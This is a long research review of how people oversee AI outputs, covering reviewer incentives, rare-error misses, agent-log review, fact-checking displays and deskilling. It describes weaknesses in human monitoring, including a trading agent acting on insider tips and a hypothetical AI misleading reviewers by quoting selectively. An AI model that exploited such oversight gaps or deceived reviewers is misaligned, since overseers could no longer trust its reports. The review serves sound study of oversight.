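Overload alone would not explain why the 50-cent bonus had an effect, since money does not increase working memory. The blue path also suggests that people don't automatically follow a conclusion they see, at least when they can tell it is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in many earlier experiments because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, if readers have to go through a whole passage to check the AI's reasoning about it, they might as well answer the question unaided.

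A maze solution is unusually easy to check, because anyone can see when a path crosses a wall. A plausible sentence in a legal or medical summary can be wrong without any such visible sign. The explanation may not show the error at all, as when an AI system leaves out a relevant case.

### Why vigilance costs more as AI improves

A reviewer and an employer can both compare the time a check takes with the time it saves and still disagree about whether to check, because they lose different amounts of time from a missed error. Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong, a check takes 27 minutes and finds every error, and the employer loses 6,000 minutes to each missed error. Checking an output saves the employer 60 minutes on average, more than the 27 it takes. If the reviewer loses only an hour explaining the same error, checking saves them less than a minute.

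Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this conflict mathematically in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and check the result, or give it to the AI system without checking. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. In the paper's main example, the worker alone gets 75% of tasks right and the AI system alone gets 65% right. If the worker detects 80% of the AI's errors, they get 86% right together. If the worker detects 30%, they get about 73% right, slightly fewer than the worker would alone.

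Because checking takes effort, a worker who is poor at it may rationally stop doing it. The model also predicts that a slight difference in checking ability or in the quality of the AI system can move a worker from careful checking to none. Two similar employees could therefore behave very differently without either being lazy or biased. A better AI system can even make some workers' output less valuable to the employer, because they delegate work they would have done better themselves. The model assumes that workers know how reliable they and the AI system are, but real workers may not.

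An employer could try to solve the problem with pay. Hamsa Bastani, who also worked on the Turkish tutoring trial, and Gérard Cachon have shown why this gets harder as AI improves, a result they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose an employer pays a bonus for every financial brief that turns out to be correct. When 10% of the AI's briefs are wrong, a perfect check raises the reviewer's chance of the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus has to be worth at least 4.5 hours' pay to justify 27 minutes of work. When 1% are wrong, it has to be worth at least 45 hours' pay. The employer has to pay this bonus on every correct brief, including the 99% that were already correct before review.

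Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. For simple bonuses like this one, the necessary pay grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More complicated schemes can slow the growth, but if pay depends only on accuracy, it still rises without limit as the AI's errors become rarer, even in schemes that spot-check a random sample.

Their remedy is to plant errors and reward reviewers for correcting them. If an employer puts a wrong figure in 5% of the briefs and pays 540 minutes' wages for each one corrected, checking earns an average of 27 minutes' wages per brief, regardless of how often the AI makes mistakes. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to look only for the planted kind.

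The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists other ways an organisation might respond to the paradox. It might delay a new AI tool, accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable tool that keeps people alert. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment with recruiters, gives some support to the last idea. Recruiters who received better AI recommendations assessed job applications less accurately than those who received worse ones. They also spent less time on each résumé and more often chose the candidate the AI recommended.

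A less drastic option is to send people only the cases that need them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in its analysis was to accept the AI's answer in confident cases and give people the uncertain ones. This saves a lot of checking, but nobody looks at the cases where the AI is confident and wrong. If such an error could be disastrous, people still need to check some of the confident answers.

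Lijo's analysis also suggests that better AI may save time without reducing the number of errors that get through. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten to fix it and 600 to deal with one that gets through. In his model, the ideal reviewer spends about 12 minutes on each output when 10% are wrong and less than one minute when 1% are wrong. In both cases, about 0.85% of outputs still contain an error when they go out. That share falls further only when the AI is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile.

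### Why reviewers miss rare errors

So far p and d have been separate, but reviewers tend to get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The same change in a reviewer would lower d from 93% to 70%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% of images or fewer contain one.

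People may miss rare targets because, after seeing many images without one, they need more evidence before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examine such shifts in a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, and note that well under 1% of real cancer screenings and baggage checks contain a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials among 60 people, and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

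Adding reviewers does not always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments on people who label images for AI systems. Combining several judgments usually reduced errors, but it did not reduce missed targets in one set of images where only 10% contained a target. Each person missed more than half of these targets, and a majority vote increases the miss rate in that case. If three reviewers each miss 60% of errors independently, the majority misses about 65%.

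Planted errors can also help people find rare targets, but only to a degree. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed in known targets and told people after each one whether they had found it. People then missed fewer rare targets, but when there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the researchers had planted it. A company that plants only wrong numbers may therefore train its reviewers to find wrong numbers but still miss false citations.

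In most of this research, people searched pictures for a target and knew what it looked like. Someone reading an AI report often doesn't know what form an error will take. We can't tell from these visual search studies whether the effect would be weaker in text that readers find interesting, or stronger because the errors are harder to recognise.

### Reviewing the steps of an AI agent

AI agents give reviewers more to check because they take many steps before answering. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people review an agent that browses the web and uses other programs. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent ran in Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which shows a written log of the agent's actions beside screenshots.

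In the first study, participants found the log long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants rejected 39% of the wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when given a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% when given a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is uncertain. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked "reasonable". A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website but not that it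 copied the wrong price.

For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full log and linked each requirement to the evidence. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with this design, compared with 271 with the ordinary log. They judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new design and 72.9% without it, but that difference is too small to mean much with 12 people. They were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, at 4.8 out of 7 with the new design compared with 3.6 without it.

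The new design made checking easier, as the highlighted paths did in the mazes, but it did not clearly make people more accurate. Easier checking helps only if wrong answers look different from right ones, which may explain the difference. In the mazes, people could see where a highlighted path crossed a wall. The checklist was based on the agent's own account, so if the agent mistakenly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick.

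In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users about why they stop checking AI outputs. The users said they adjusted their effort to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI system. Repeated good results also led them to stop checking. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some stopped deliberately for unimportant work. Others realised only later that they had stopped, for example when one found that an article the AI had cited did not exist.

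These accounts are mostly consistent with people trying to save effort. But people may give sensible reasons afterwards for something they did without much thought, so the same researchers also ran an experiment. In it, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the problem, because the total should have been zero.

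The researchers followed what people did in the 71 hidden-defect tasks with a recorded outcome.

| How far people got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did more than the required automatic check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it after such a check | 26 |

People fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total fixed to 28, or 39%. They left the other 43 unfixed, and in 34 of those tasks they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

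Most of these failures were not simple deference, since people relied on the automatic check alone in only six tasks. Far more often, they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work, neither of which was likely to reveal the defect. Higher pay might have made them try harder, but it wouldn't have given them the idea of testing a refund. Knowledge of the programming language seems to have helped more. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

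In other tasks, a failed automatic check made the defect obvious. People fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after one of these, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the interviews and the research on rare errors. A visible failure may make people more careful until the next success reassures them.

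### What a measured limit would need

This evidence doesn't support a general limit on the number of pages, claims or steps a reviewer can check before deferring. Even for the financial briefs, with the costs fixed, the error rate at which a full check becomes worthwhile ranges from 4.5% to 15%, depending on how many errors reviewers catch. Checking time varies at least as much. Lijo cites figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, in which experts needed 109 minutes to review work that took 404 minutes to produce. Nine figures that a reader can look up separately are also easier to check than nine interdependent steps.

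An organisation could still measure a limit for one kind of output, one group of reviewers and a fixed amount of time. It would give the reviewers increasing amounts of material containing known errors, and record how many errors they corrected, how many correct items they rejected and how long they took. The limit would be the largest amount at which they still caught the share of errors the task requires, which would be very different for a hospital and a marketing department.

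The known errors should come from the AI system's own past mistakes, since reviewers may find invented ones easier to spot. They should also be about as rare as in real work, because a test in which half the outputs are wrong would probably make reviewers look better than they are. But rare errors require a long test. If 1% of outputs are wrong, reviewers have to check 3,000 outputs to see 30 errors.

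To learn what to do about the limit, the organisation would have to vary reviewers' pay and whether they can see the AI's conclusion, as well as the amount of material. If reviewers caught more errors when offered a bonus, they had been saving effort. If they caught more when the conclusion was hidden, seeing it had been swaying their judgment. If only shortening the material helped, overload would be the likely cause.

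The organisation also needs to know how often the AI system is wrong. Lijo calculates that about 67 fully checked, error-free briefs would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 4.5%. A threshold of 0.85% would require 352. A new version of the AI system may make different mistakes, so the organisation would have to restart the count with each update.

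## Showing reviewers a verdict, an explanation or only the evidence

An organisation can test whether an AI system's conclusion sways reviewers by showing the conclusion to some of them and only the evidence to others. Jain and colleagues made this comparison at Google DeepMind in a fact-checking experiment with ten displays.

### The fact-checking task

The reviewers checked 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical case, a user asks why some lakes are green, the chatbot explains that phosphorus and nitrogen feed algae, and the reviewer decides whether one sentence of the explanation is accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already rated each sentence, and the researchers treated their majority view as correct.

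The AI assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for this task. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and used the most common verdict. They measured the assistant's confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict.

The assistant alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually, and 80.6% of the time when a majority of several people's ratings decided each sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident (62% or lower), the human majority was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the assistant.

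The researchers could therefore improve on both by routing some items to people and leaving the rest to the AI system. When the human majority decided these 280 sentences and the assistant decided the others, 89.3% of all ratings were correct. The gain is small because people corrected the ratings of only about 30 more sentences than they made wrong, out of 1,918.

### Results for the ten displays

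The researchers then tested what kind of help would make people more accurate on the 280 uncertain sentences. They divided reviewers into ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no help, and the other nine each saw a different part of the assistant's output, with warnings that it could be misleading.

The table shows how often individual reviewers were right. "Higher" and "lower" mark statistically significant differences from the group without help.

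| What reviewers saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence and reasoning, with or without confidence | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict only | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
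| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Lower |
| Debate between two opposing cases | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(One chart caption gives 69.3% for people without help, but the paper's other figures fit 67.3%. The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

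Quoted evidence was the only help that significantly raised reviewers' overall accuracy. It raised accuracy by eight percentage points when the assistant's hidden verdict was right and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Reasoning shown with a verdict raised accuracy by about 15 points when the verdict was right but lowered it by about 16 when the verdict was wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

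Evidence can be useful even when the assistant draws the wrong conclusion from it. In a sample output on the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, the assistant quotes one page that says adults need 40 mg a day and another that says strawberries contain 58.8 mg per 100 g. If the assistant had misread these figures and called the claim false, a reviewer who saw only the quotations could still have reached the right answer.

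Showing reviewers search results without selected quotations made no clear difference, so removing the verdict was not enough. Reviewers apparently also needed the assistant to pick out the relevant passages.

In the debate display, the assistant argued in one output that the sentence was accurate and in another that it was inaccurate. Reviewers did not over-rely on either output, but they also did not benefit when one was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have ignored the debate because it was twice as long as the next longest display. They also had not trained the assistant to argue both sides, so a better debate might have helped more.

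### Whether reviewers were saving effort

Reviewers don't seem to have followed wrong verdicts just to save work, since every form of help made them slower. In a further test, the researchers gave people a reason to be more careful by offering a bonus equal to an hour's pay to anyone who got at least 80% of their ratings right. Among people working without help, the bonus raised accuracy from 61% to 67% on the sentences where the assistant was wrong. Reviewers who saw reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than people who worked alone for the same bonus.

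Higher pay did reduce over-reliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but the mistakes there were visible. A mistaken argument about a fact may look sound even to a careful reader. The fact-checking results therefore suggest that the conclusion influenced how people interpreted the evidence. They do not rule out that reviewers were trying to save effort, because many may have thought they could not reach the 80% target. The researchers also ran the assisted bonus groups a week after the groups without a bonus.

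The advantage of quoted evidence over no aid, the main result, is promising but not secure. It had a p-value of .023, which would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for comparing nine displays with the unaided group. Among people working for a bonus, the advantage was only 3.5 points and could easily be due to chance. The evidence that a verdict alone is safer than a verdict with a confidence score is also weak, because the estimated harm from that combination was only slightly larger than the harm from some displays that missed statistical significance.

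### Combining evidence with routing

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence display with 264 people to get enough ratings for a majority vote. Individuals were right on 75.1% of the 280 uncertain sentences, and the majority was right on 84.5%. With the assistant deciding the other sentences, 91.3% of the full set was correct, compared with 89.3% for people working without help and 87.7% for the assistant alone.

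The evidence may not account for all of the extra two points. This experiment was open to everyone who had taken part before, so its reviewers probably had more practice than those who produced the 89.3% figure. In a later wave, practised people working without help brought the combined score to 90.3%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they then used to measure accuracy, which tends to make any routing rule look more accurate than it is.

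### What changed with practice

In that later wave, unaided reviewers were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% at the start, and on 74.1% of the 280 uncertain ones, up from 67.3%. Quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference. Reviewers shown the full output, including verdicts and confidence, were now less accurate on the uncertain sentences than unaided reviewers (70.0% compared with 74.1%, p = .004).

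This resembles expertise reversal, in which guidance that helps beginners hinders people who know more, but the cause may differ. In the classroom experiments the guidance was correct, so any harm had to come from redundant reading or lost practice. Here the assistant's verdict was wrong on about 40% of the sentences, so a skilled reviewer could do worse just by following it instead of their own more accurate judgment.

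The figures fit this simpler explanation. People who saw the reasoning and verdicts were right 69.8% of the time in the earlier wave, without confidence scores, and 70.0% in the later one, with them. Unaided reviewers' accuracy rose by almost seven points between the waves. If the verdict largely determines what people answer, their own skill adds little, and more skilled people lose more accuracy by following it.

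Redundant text explains the results less well. The earlier reviewers spent much longer on each sentence when they saw quoted evidence. Practised reviewers also had more to read when they saw it, but it did not make them less accurate.

Breaking the results down by whether the verdict was right could settle the question. If experienced reviewers did worse only when the verdict was wrong, it had overridden their own knowledge. If they also did worse when it was right, redundancy would be the more likely explanation. Jain and colleagues give this breakdown for the earlier wave but not for the practised wave.

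The reviewers also differed between waves in ways other than practice. The later wave was open to the whole pool, and people could take part in more than one experiment. Those who came back may have been keener or better from the start, and some had practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Reviewers rated about 13 sentences an hour in the later wave, down from 25 in the first, although the later figure includes people who also had to read the assistance they were given. The rise in unaided accuracy could therefore reflect learning, a different mix of people, more time on each sentence, or all three.

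None of this accounts for the harm from verdicts, because the later wave had its own unaided group working at the same time. But it does mean we can't be sure whether practice itself turned useful help into harmful help. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and randomly assign them to a display at each stage.

### A larger study of safety tasks

Overseeing AI systems involves more than fact-checking. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. Depending on the item, people judged whether a household robot should carry out or refuse an instruction, whether an AI system's message was deceptive, or whether statements about a culture were true. Three people judged each item under each condition, and the study used their most common answer.

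The researchers tested two forms of help. In one, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short argument. The answers appeared in random order, and reviewers could not see which one the model favoured or how confident it was. In the other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the reviewer.

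| Form of help | AI system wrong, alone | AI system wrong, with help | Change when AI system right | All items, alone | All items, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Smaller questions | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points | 62.5% | 64.5% |

The overall scores hide a large drop in accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong. Of these roughly 1,370 items, people working alone got about 500 right, while people who saw Sonnet's candidate answers got only about 280 right. The drop barely affected the overall score because Sonnet was right on nearly twice as many items as it got wrong, so a smaller improvement on the items it got right made up for most of the loss.

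In one item, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The correct answer was that the report was not deceptive, and all three people working alone said so. Three others read candidate answers, which included the correct one and an argument that the agent was obscuring the real reason for the trade. All three called the report deceptive, though with less confidence than the people who worked alone.

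Hiding the model's ranking did not solve the problem. When Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first but the list also included the correct one, people who chose from the list picked the correct answer only 11% of the time on the deception task and 16% of the time on a task about which of two replies a user had preferred. The arguments may have revealed which answer the model had ranked first. In one example, the argument for the correct answer began with a weak "one could argue".

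Splitting up the task also left reviewers with less to decide than intended. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so reviewers were mostly looking over small AI verdicts. For one pair of replies, every filled-in answer favoured the same reply, and all three reviewers chose it. The three people working alone chose the other reply, which the original user also preferred.

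### Why the researchers do not call the effect causal

Shi and colleagues describe these differences as observational. They recruited people for the conditions in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. On the robot task, for example, 11 people worked alone, 21 saw candidate answers and 43 had the smaller questions. If the 11 were unusually careful, their results would make the help look harmful.

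The researchers found and fixed two errors that had distorted these comparisons. In older data, some items rated without help had about seven ratings instead of three. Larger groups vote more accurately, so working alone looked better than it was. On the cultural questions, software had discarded 25.8% of unaided ratings because of how people typed their answers, but only 0.08% of ratings from people who were given the smaller questions. This difference had created most of the apparent benefit of the smaller questions.

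The two forms of help also came from different models, so the results cannot show which form is better. "AI system wrong" refers to an answer the model gave separately, which may differ from the advice a reviewer saw. On two of the tasks, the model could search the web when giving its separate answers but not when helping reviewers. On one of these, a set of factual questions, candidate answers lowered human accuracy by 26.3 points. Some of that loss probably came from the model giving worse advice without web search.

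Even so, the pattern matches that of the fact-checking experiment, where the researchers did keep the groups separate and test the unaided group alongside most of the others. In both studies, people who saw the AI system's answers did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

### Why routing gained so little

People and Sonnet were about equally accurate in the 2026 study (62.5% and 65.3% of items right), but they made different mistakes. A perfect router, which chose the correct answer whenever either had it, would have scored 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human and AI partners. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, routing scored an average of 0.3 points lower than always using the more accurate partner.

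Sending an item to people instead of Sonnet helps only when people are right and Sonnet is wrong, which was true of 12.7% of items. It hurts when Sonnet is right and people are wrong, which was true of 15.5%. A router that sent a random half of the items to people would therefore gain about 6.4 percentage points of accuracy and lose about 7.8. To do better than Sonnet alone, a router has to send people more items of the first kind than of the second.

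Confidence was a poor guide to which answers were correct. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the correct one about 73% of the time, and Gemini's about 68% of the time. Agreement between the human reviewers was higher for the correct answer 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Adjusting the confidence scores so that "80% confident" meant right 80% of the time did not reliably separate correct answers from mistakes.

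The most worrying errors are the ones AI systems make confidently. For unsafe instructions to the household robot, one rule decided whether to keep a model's answer by comparing the agreement among the model's answers with the agreement among people. On 39 items that people got right, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time, and the rule kept Sonnet's answer on all of them.

Routing worked better in the DeepMind study partly because the study used a single type of task and a confidence measure that tracked accuracy well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* had already found that this success did not carry over easily to a mix of tasks, where routing raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. On deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying its mistakes.

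That paper also tested showing people the model's two most likely answers on items where the model was unsure. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and did not change significantly when it was wrong. The researchers call this over-reliance, but the result is better evidence that the help failed to expose errors than that it caused them.

### Written explanations and highlighting

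An explanation can make an argument or just point to part of the material. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two with 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited from an online panel. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for instance because it recognised the student's effort instead of just saying "good job".

Each person reviewed 20 replies in each of the five displays. GPT-4 supplied the verdicts and explanations, and the researchers selected the replies so that GPT-4 was right on 80% of them. The table gives averages for all 95 people, weighted by the size of the two groups. The times are approximate and leave out extreme values.

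| Display | Overall accuracy | Wrong when AI verdict wrong | Wrong when AI verdict right | Time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71% | 53% | 24% | 7 seconds |
| Verdict | 72% | 71% | 17% | 6 seconds |
| Verdict and highlighting | 74% | 72% | 15% | 12 seconds |
| Verdict and written reasoning | 74% | 77% | 14% | 11 seconds |
| Verdict, highlighting and reasoning | 75% | 78% | 12% | 12 seconds |

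Written reasoning made people significantly more likely to accept the AI's wrong verdicts and less likely to reject its correct ones. Highlighting had no significant effect on either. Neither type of explanation made people significantly more accurate than the verdict alone did, but both made them take considerably longer. People with AI help scored below the 80% they would have reached by copying every verdict.

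These results do not show that highlighting protects people from wrong verdicts. The verdict alone raised people's error rate from 53% to 71% on cases the AI system got wrong, and adding highlighting did no clear further harm. Every display with highlighting also included the verdict, so the researchers did not test highlighting as evidence without a conclusion.

The trained tutors followed wrong verdicts less often than the online recruits, but they also rejected correct ones more often and were slightly less accurate overall. Without AI help, the two groups had done about equally well, so the tutors' professional experience had not made them better at this task. Chen and colleagues attribute the tutors' resistance to scepticism or confidence in their own expertise. The result is therefore weak evidence about expertise reversal, which depends on what people know about the task itself.

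### Limiting content or limiting conclusions

The fact-checking results favour leaving out the AI system's conclusion over shortening what reviewers have to read. A bare verdict is about the shortest help a designer can offer, but it did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Search results with quotations worked best, although they took much longer to read.

Removing the stated verdict may not stop an AI output from steering reviewers. Shi and colleagues hid the model's ranking, but its arguments and filled-in answers still seemed to steer people. In the fact-checking study, reasoning without a verdict caused no clear harm, but it did not raise overall accuracy either. Designers should therefore assume that a one-sided argument, or a series of partial answers, may convey a verdict without stating it.

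Withholding an AI system's conclusions can make reviewers less accurate when the system is usually right. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people classified statements as true or false, sometimes with the AI system's estimate of the probability that each was true. When they had to decide every case themselves, they were significantly more accurate with the estimate. They could have done even better by relying more on the system's confident estimates, but they were overconfident in their own information.

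Once the AI system decided the cases it was confident about by itself, showing people its estimate for the remaining ones added almost nothing. This fits the DeepMind result, since the system's conclusions are least useful when it is unsure. The best display therefore depends on which cases reach the reviewer. A designer who tests displays on all cases may choose to show a verdict that does harm on the uncertain ones.

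Better AI systems weaken the case for hiding their conclusions from reviewers to improve average accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best combination of people and AI would barely outperform the AI alone on their task. The remaining reason to hide the conclusions is to preserve reviewers' check on the system's mistakes. An overall score can hide the loss of that check, as it did in the safety study.

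Only the DeepMind study tested quoted evidence without a verdict, and its assistant made mistakes but was not trying to mislead reviewers. Selecting quotations involves a judgment about what matters. An AI system that was trying to mislead could quote real pages accurately and leave out the one that contradicts it. A reviewer who saw only its selection would have no reason to look for that page.

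## Keeping reviewers able to judge, and what withholding help costs

A reviewer can notice that an AI system has left out an important page only if they know the subject well enough to expect that page. They gained that knowledge from earlier work, and they will need it again when next year's AI systems make different mistakes. Generating and recalling answers may do little to improve today's verdict, but it matters over a year because reviewers are still learning the subject.

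Suppose a reviewer checks twenty AI-written programs a day, and an assistant marks the suspicious line in each. The reviewer may look at each line, agree and be right every time, but no longer has to remember which mistakes are common or work out where one might be. In Bjork and Bjork's theory, the harm depends on what the reviewer knew at the start. Experienced reviewers lose retrieval strength but keep their storage strength, so the skill should return quickly with practice. Reviewers who have relied on the assistant since their first week have little skill to recover. The experts' loss is usually called deskilling. A newer term, never-skilling, describes what happens to the beginners and is the title of a piece in The Next Web.

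### Learning a code library with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help keeps programmers from gaining a new skill. They recruited 52 developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that keeps counting while other functions run. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

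Developers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The assistant did not make developers significantly faster, although four of the 26 without it ran out of time on the second task and nobody with it did.

The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which reviewers of AI-written programs have to do. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. They had not planned to compare question types, so this result is less certain than the overall gap.

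They also watched recordings of how people used the assistant and sorted most of them into six groups.

| How developers used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
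| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Those who left the debugging to the assistant learned least, but the groups were tiny. People also chose how to work, so weaker developers may have needed more help with errors. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. Unlike many students in earlier experiments, the developers with AI seem to have noticed the loss, since they rated their own learning lower than the developers without AI rated theirs.

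### Detection rates in colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of experts losing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspected ones on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and in 22.4% of the 648 later ones. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

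Chance is an unlikely explanation (p = .009), but something other than AI may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the system arrived. Doctors may have found less because they were busier. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way.

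A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the rates before and after the AI period were about the same. The six experienced doctors found growths in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations before, during and after AI, with no significant differences.

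Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A loss that disappears once people work alone again would fit both results, and Bjork and Bjork's theory predicts such a loss for experts. But the Norwegian trial did not measure unaided detection during the AI period, so it cannot show that the doctors lost and then recovered a skill. AI also did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more, so they may never have relied on it.

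### When AI help trains its users

AI help can also leave people more skilled. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital with 576 medical trainees who were new to reading scans. After a lecture and a workshop on ten cases, each trainee judged whether the growths on 30 lung scans were cancerous. The AI system outlined the growth and gave a probability of cancer. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

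In the first experiment, the researchers randomly varied whether trainees had AI in the workshop, during the 30 scans, in both or in neither.

| AI in the workshop | AI during the 30 scans | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% |

Trainees who had learned with AI therefore did slightly better without it than those who had learned without AI. In the second experiment, trainees who had AI for only the first 15 scans were right on 87.7% of the last 15, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) also reports that doctors who had trained with AI performed better colonoscopies later, though it studied only six doctors.

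He and colleagues argue that these trainees learned because the scan stayed in view and they still had to make the diagnosis. They could compare the AI system's probability with what they saw. By contrast, a developer who pastes in finished code can complete the task without looking at how the code works. The best trainees also won a cash award, which gave everyone a reason to study the scans. The researchers did not test experts or whether the gain lasted.

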